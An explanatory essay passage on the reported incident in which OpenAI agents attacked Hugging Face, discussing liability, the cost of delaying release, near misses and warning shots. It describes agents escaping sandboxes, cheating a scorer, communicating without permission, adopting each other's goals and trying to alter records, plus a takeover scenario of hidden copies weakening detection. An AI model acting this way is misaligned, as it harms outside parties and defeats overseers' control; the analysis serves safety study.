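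ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, requested compensation in the form of $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. He also asked for details of the attack to be released so that others could study them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. OpenAI published its technical report about five weeks after disclosing its role. Careful investigations take time, but during those weeks other developers were running similar agents without knowing what had gone wrong.

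### Liability and compensation

It is unclear whether an agent's developer commits a crime when the agent breaks into another company's computers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking a website is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

An injured company can also bring a civil claim. In a negligence case, it generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so what the developer knew matters. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told top executives that models weren't being monitored properly during testing. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule.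 Marcus predicts that such evidence will lead to high punitive damages if anyone sues. At the least, a company that ignored a specific warning would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. This gives it a reason to avoid trials whose expected losses exceed their value, and the injured person doesn't have to prove what happened inside the company. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies a version of this rule to defective software sold from December 9, 2026. But it compensates only individuals and covers only products on the market, so it probably would not have helped Hugging Face, a company attacked by an unreleased model.

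Liability works badly if nobody can trace the agent to its developer, as Hugging Face couldn't at first, or if the developer can't pay. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank has little more to lose from a $5 million judgment than from a $500,000 one. Governments could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer covering the payments agent's trial would have to charge at least $250,000 to break even, so the developer would pay for the risk before the trial instead of after a loss. However, insurers also need data about rare failures, and they have little.

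Stricter liability can discourage useful work as well. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Developers who fear lawsuits may also hide their failures, which would keep others from learning from them. Aviation has partly avoided this problem through a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, where pilots and others can report unintentional safety mistakes with some protection from penalties. A similar system for agents could collect reports of near misses, and people who were harmed could still sue.

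### The cost of waiting

The best-known attempt to measure the harm of waiting for a safer machine comes from research on automated cars. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared three policies, which allowed these cars on American roads once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they modelled. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

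Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in the United States every year, so a car that is only slightly safer starts saving lives at once. Waiting for a nearly perfect car leaves more people exposed to the higher risk of human driving.

The comparison with agents fails in several ways. Nobody has a similar count of the harm people do when they answer email or repair websites, so it is hard to tell when an agent doing that work is safer. Copies of an agent can also fail together or coordinate an attack, which could harm many more people than the few killed in one car crash. An agent's failure may go unnoticed for months, unlike a crash. And an agent powerful enough for the first-critical-try argument to apply might prevent people from correcting it, whereas engineers can still improve the next car after a crash.

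Even RAND's most permissive policy requires evidence that the car is safer than a human driver. Kalra and Susan Paddock, also of RAND, calculated in 2016 that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed no more people per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. The research supports releasing imperfect cars, but also shows how hard it can be to establish that they are safe enough.

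A company can calculate the cost of delay for its own agents. Suppose the booking agent and the payments agent each produce $60,000 of value a day before losses, and 90 days of analysis would halve each agent's failure rate.

| | Booking agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per day | $200 | About $50,200 |
| Net value per day | $59,800 | About $9,800 |
| Value lost in 90 days of delay | About $5.4 million | About $880,000 |
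| Daily saving from halving failures | $100 | About $25,100 |
| Time to recover the cost of delay | About 147 years | About 35 days |

The company should release the booking agent and analyse the payments agent, even though their failure rates are identical. But if the analysis found nothing, the company would have lost $880,000 and gained only some confidence. And if sick or poor people urgently needed the payments agent's work, its earnings wouldn't measure what they lost by waiting.

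### Whether failures teach

People learn from a failure only if they investigate it and act on what they find. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is evidence that a large failure can prompt them to do both. Besides the monitoring changes and the training pause described earlier, OpenAI quarantined the model that drove the attack, built more isolated sandboxes and tightened control over model weights. It also identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to raise their scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals.

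OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later understood that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. A company with misaligned agents has to change how it trains them as well as close the holes in its sandbox. In early July, OpenAI only closed holes, and the agents soon got around those fixes.

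Outsiders can misunderstand a failure even more easily. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, at first believed that a few agents had escaped separately to steal the answers to their test. Cotra is an expert on this kind of risk and had read OpenAI's first account, but was wrong about the attack's scale and purpose. Someone designing safeguards from the early reports might have protected the answers but left the agents free to communicate.

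Smaller failures had taught OpenAI much less. thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* points to months of earlier sandbox escapes and warnings. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also emphasises OpenAI's missed chances to spot the agents. This weakens the claim that small early failures let developers avoid serious later ones, because OpenAI had the small failures first but made its largest changes after the serious one.

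### A warning shot that might be the last

A warning shot is a failure that does limited damage but shows that something much worse could happen. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people used the term for the Hugging Face attack, which could have had far worse consequences if it had hit a hospital or power grid.

Cotra considers the July attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. Six months earlier, in a typical publicly known case of cheating, one agent edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days, sometimes sacrificed their own chance of success to help the group, and looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. Cotra puts the attack more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents gaining control of the AI company itself.

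In this scenario, agents would first keep a hidden group of copies running on the company's computers. Those copies would weaken the systems meant to find them and would recruit newer models, while staff handed over more and more of the company's work. Cotra expects leading agents to be able to take the first step within about six months of the August report. The later steps would take longer, and governments and armies might depend on the agents by then.

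Cotra thinks there may be no clearer warning because the July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive people. Future agents might hide their actions from investigators, and companies might suppress the signs of a problem without fixing its cause. The number of known failures could then fall even if the agents had not improved.

The estimate of "more than half" is a personal judgment, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many left obvious traces. To carry out Cotra's scenario, they would need more skill and lasting goals beyond their tasks. Still, a group of agents that learns to protect its access in order to cheat could do some of the same things without wanting power for its own sake. The prediction that warnings will become harder to see is more convincing than the timetable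 because it requires only that agents get better at hiding what they do.

OpenAI accepted part of this reading. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said it would slow capability growth when its safeguards fell behind. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI consiglia di rallentare lo sviluppo dei modelli AI*, Pachocki said in September that no AI company had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed, and he hoped for a voluntary slowdown until companies agreed on safety standards. OpenAI's public position moved closer to its critics' after the attack, but it kept developing and releasing models.

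### When near misses seem normal

Repeated warnings can also make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart on a cold morning in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed completely. Engineers had found damage to the seals after several earlier flights. The designers hadn't intended any damage, but each safe return made it seem more acceptable.

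People often take too much reassurance from near misses. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option. Suppose each sandbox escape has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. There is still about a 60% chance that ten escapes will pass without a disaster, so a developer that has seen ten harmless escapes has learned very little about whether the eleventh will be harmless.

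Near misses with AI agents are already common enough for this to be a danger. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had all disclosed tests in which agents acted against outsiders. Each new case surprises people less, and a developer can truthfully say that others have had the same problem. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the implications of even the Hugging Face attack.

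A company can guard against this by judging a failure by the harm it could have caused. Suppose the shop's email agent tries to send the customer list to a stranger, but the message bounces because the address has a typo. The agent made the same mistake as if the message had arrived, so the shop should halt it under the same rule. The shop can learn from this serious failure without anyone being harmed, but only if it decided beforehand that a bounced message counts. Otherwise, it may be tempted to record a minor fault.
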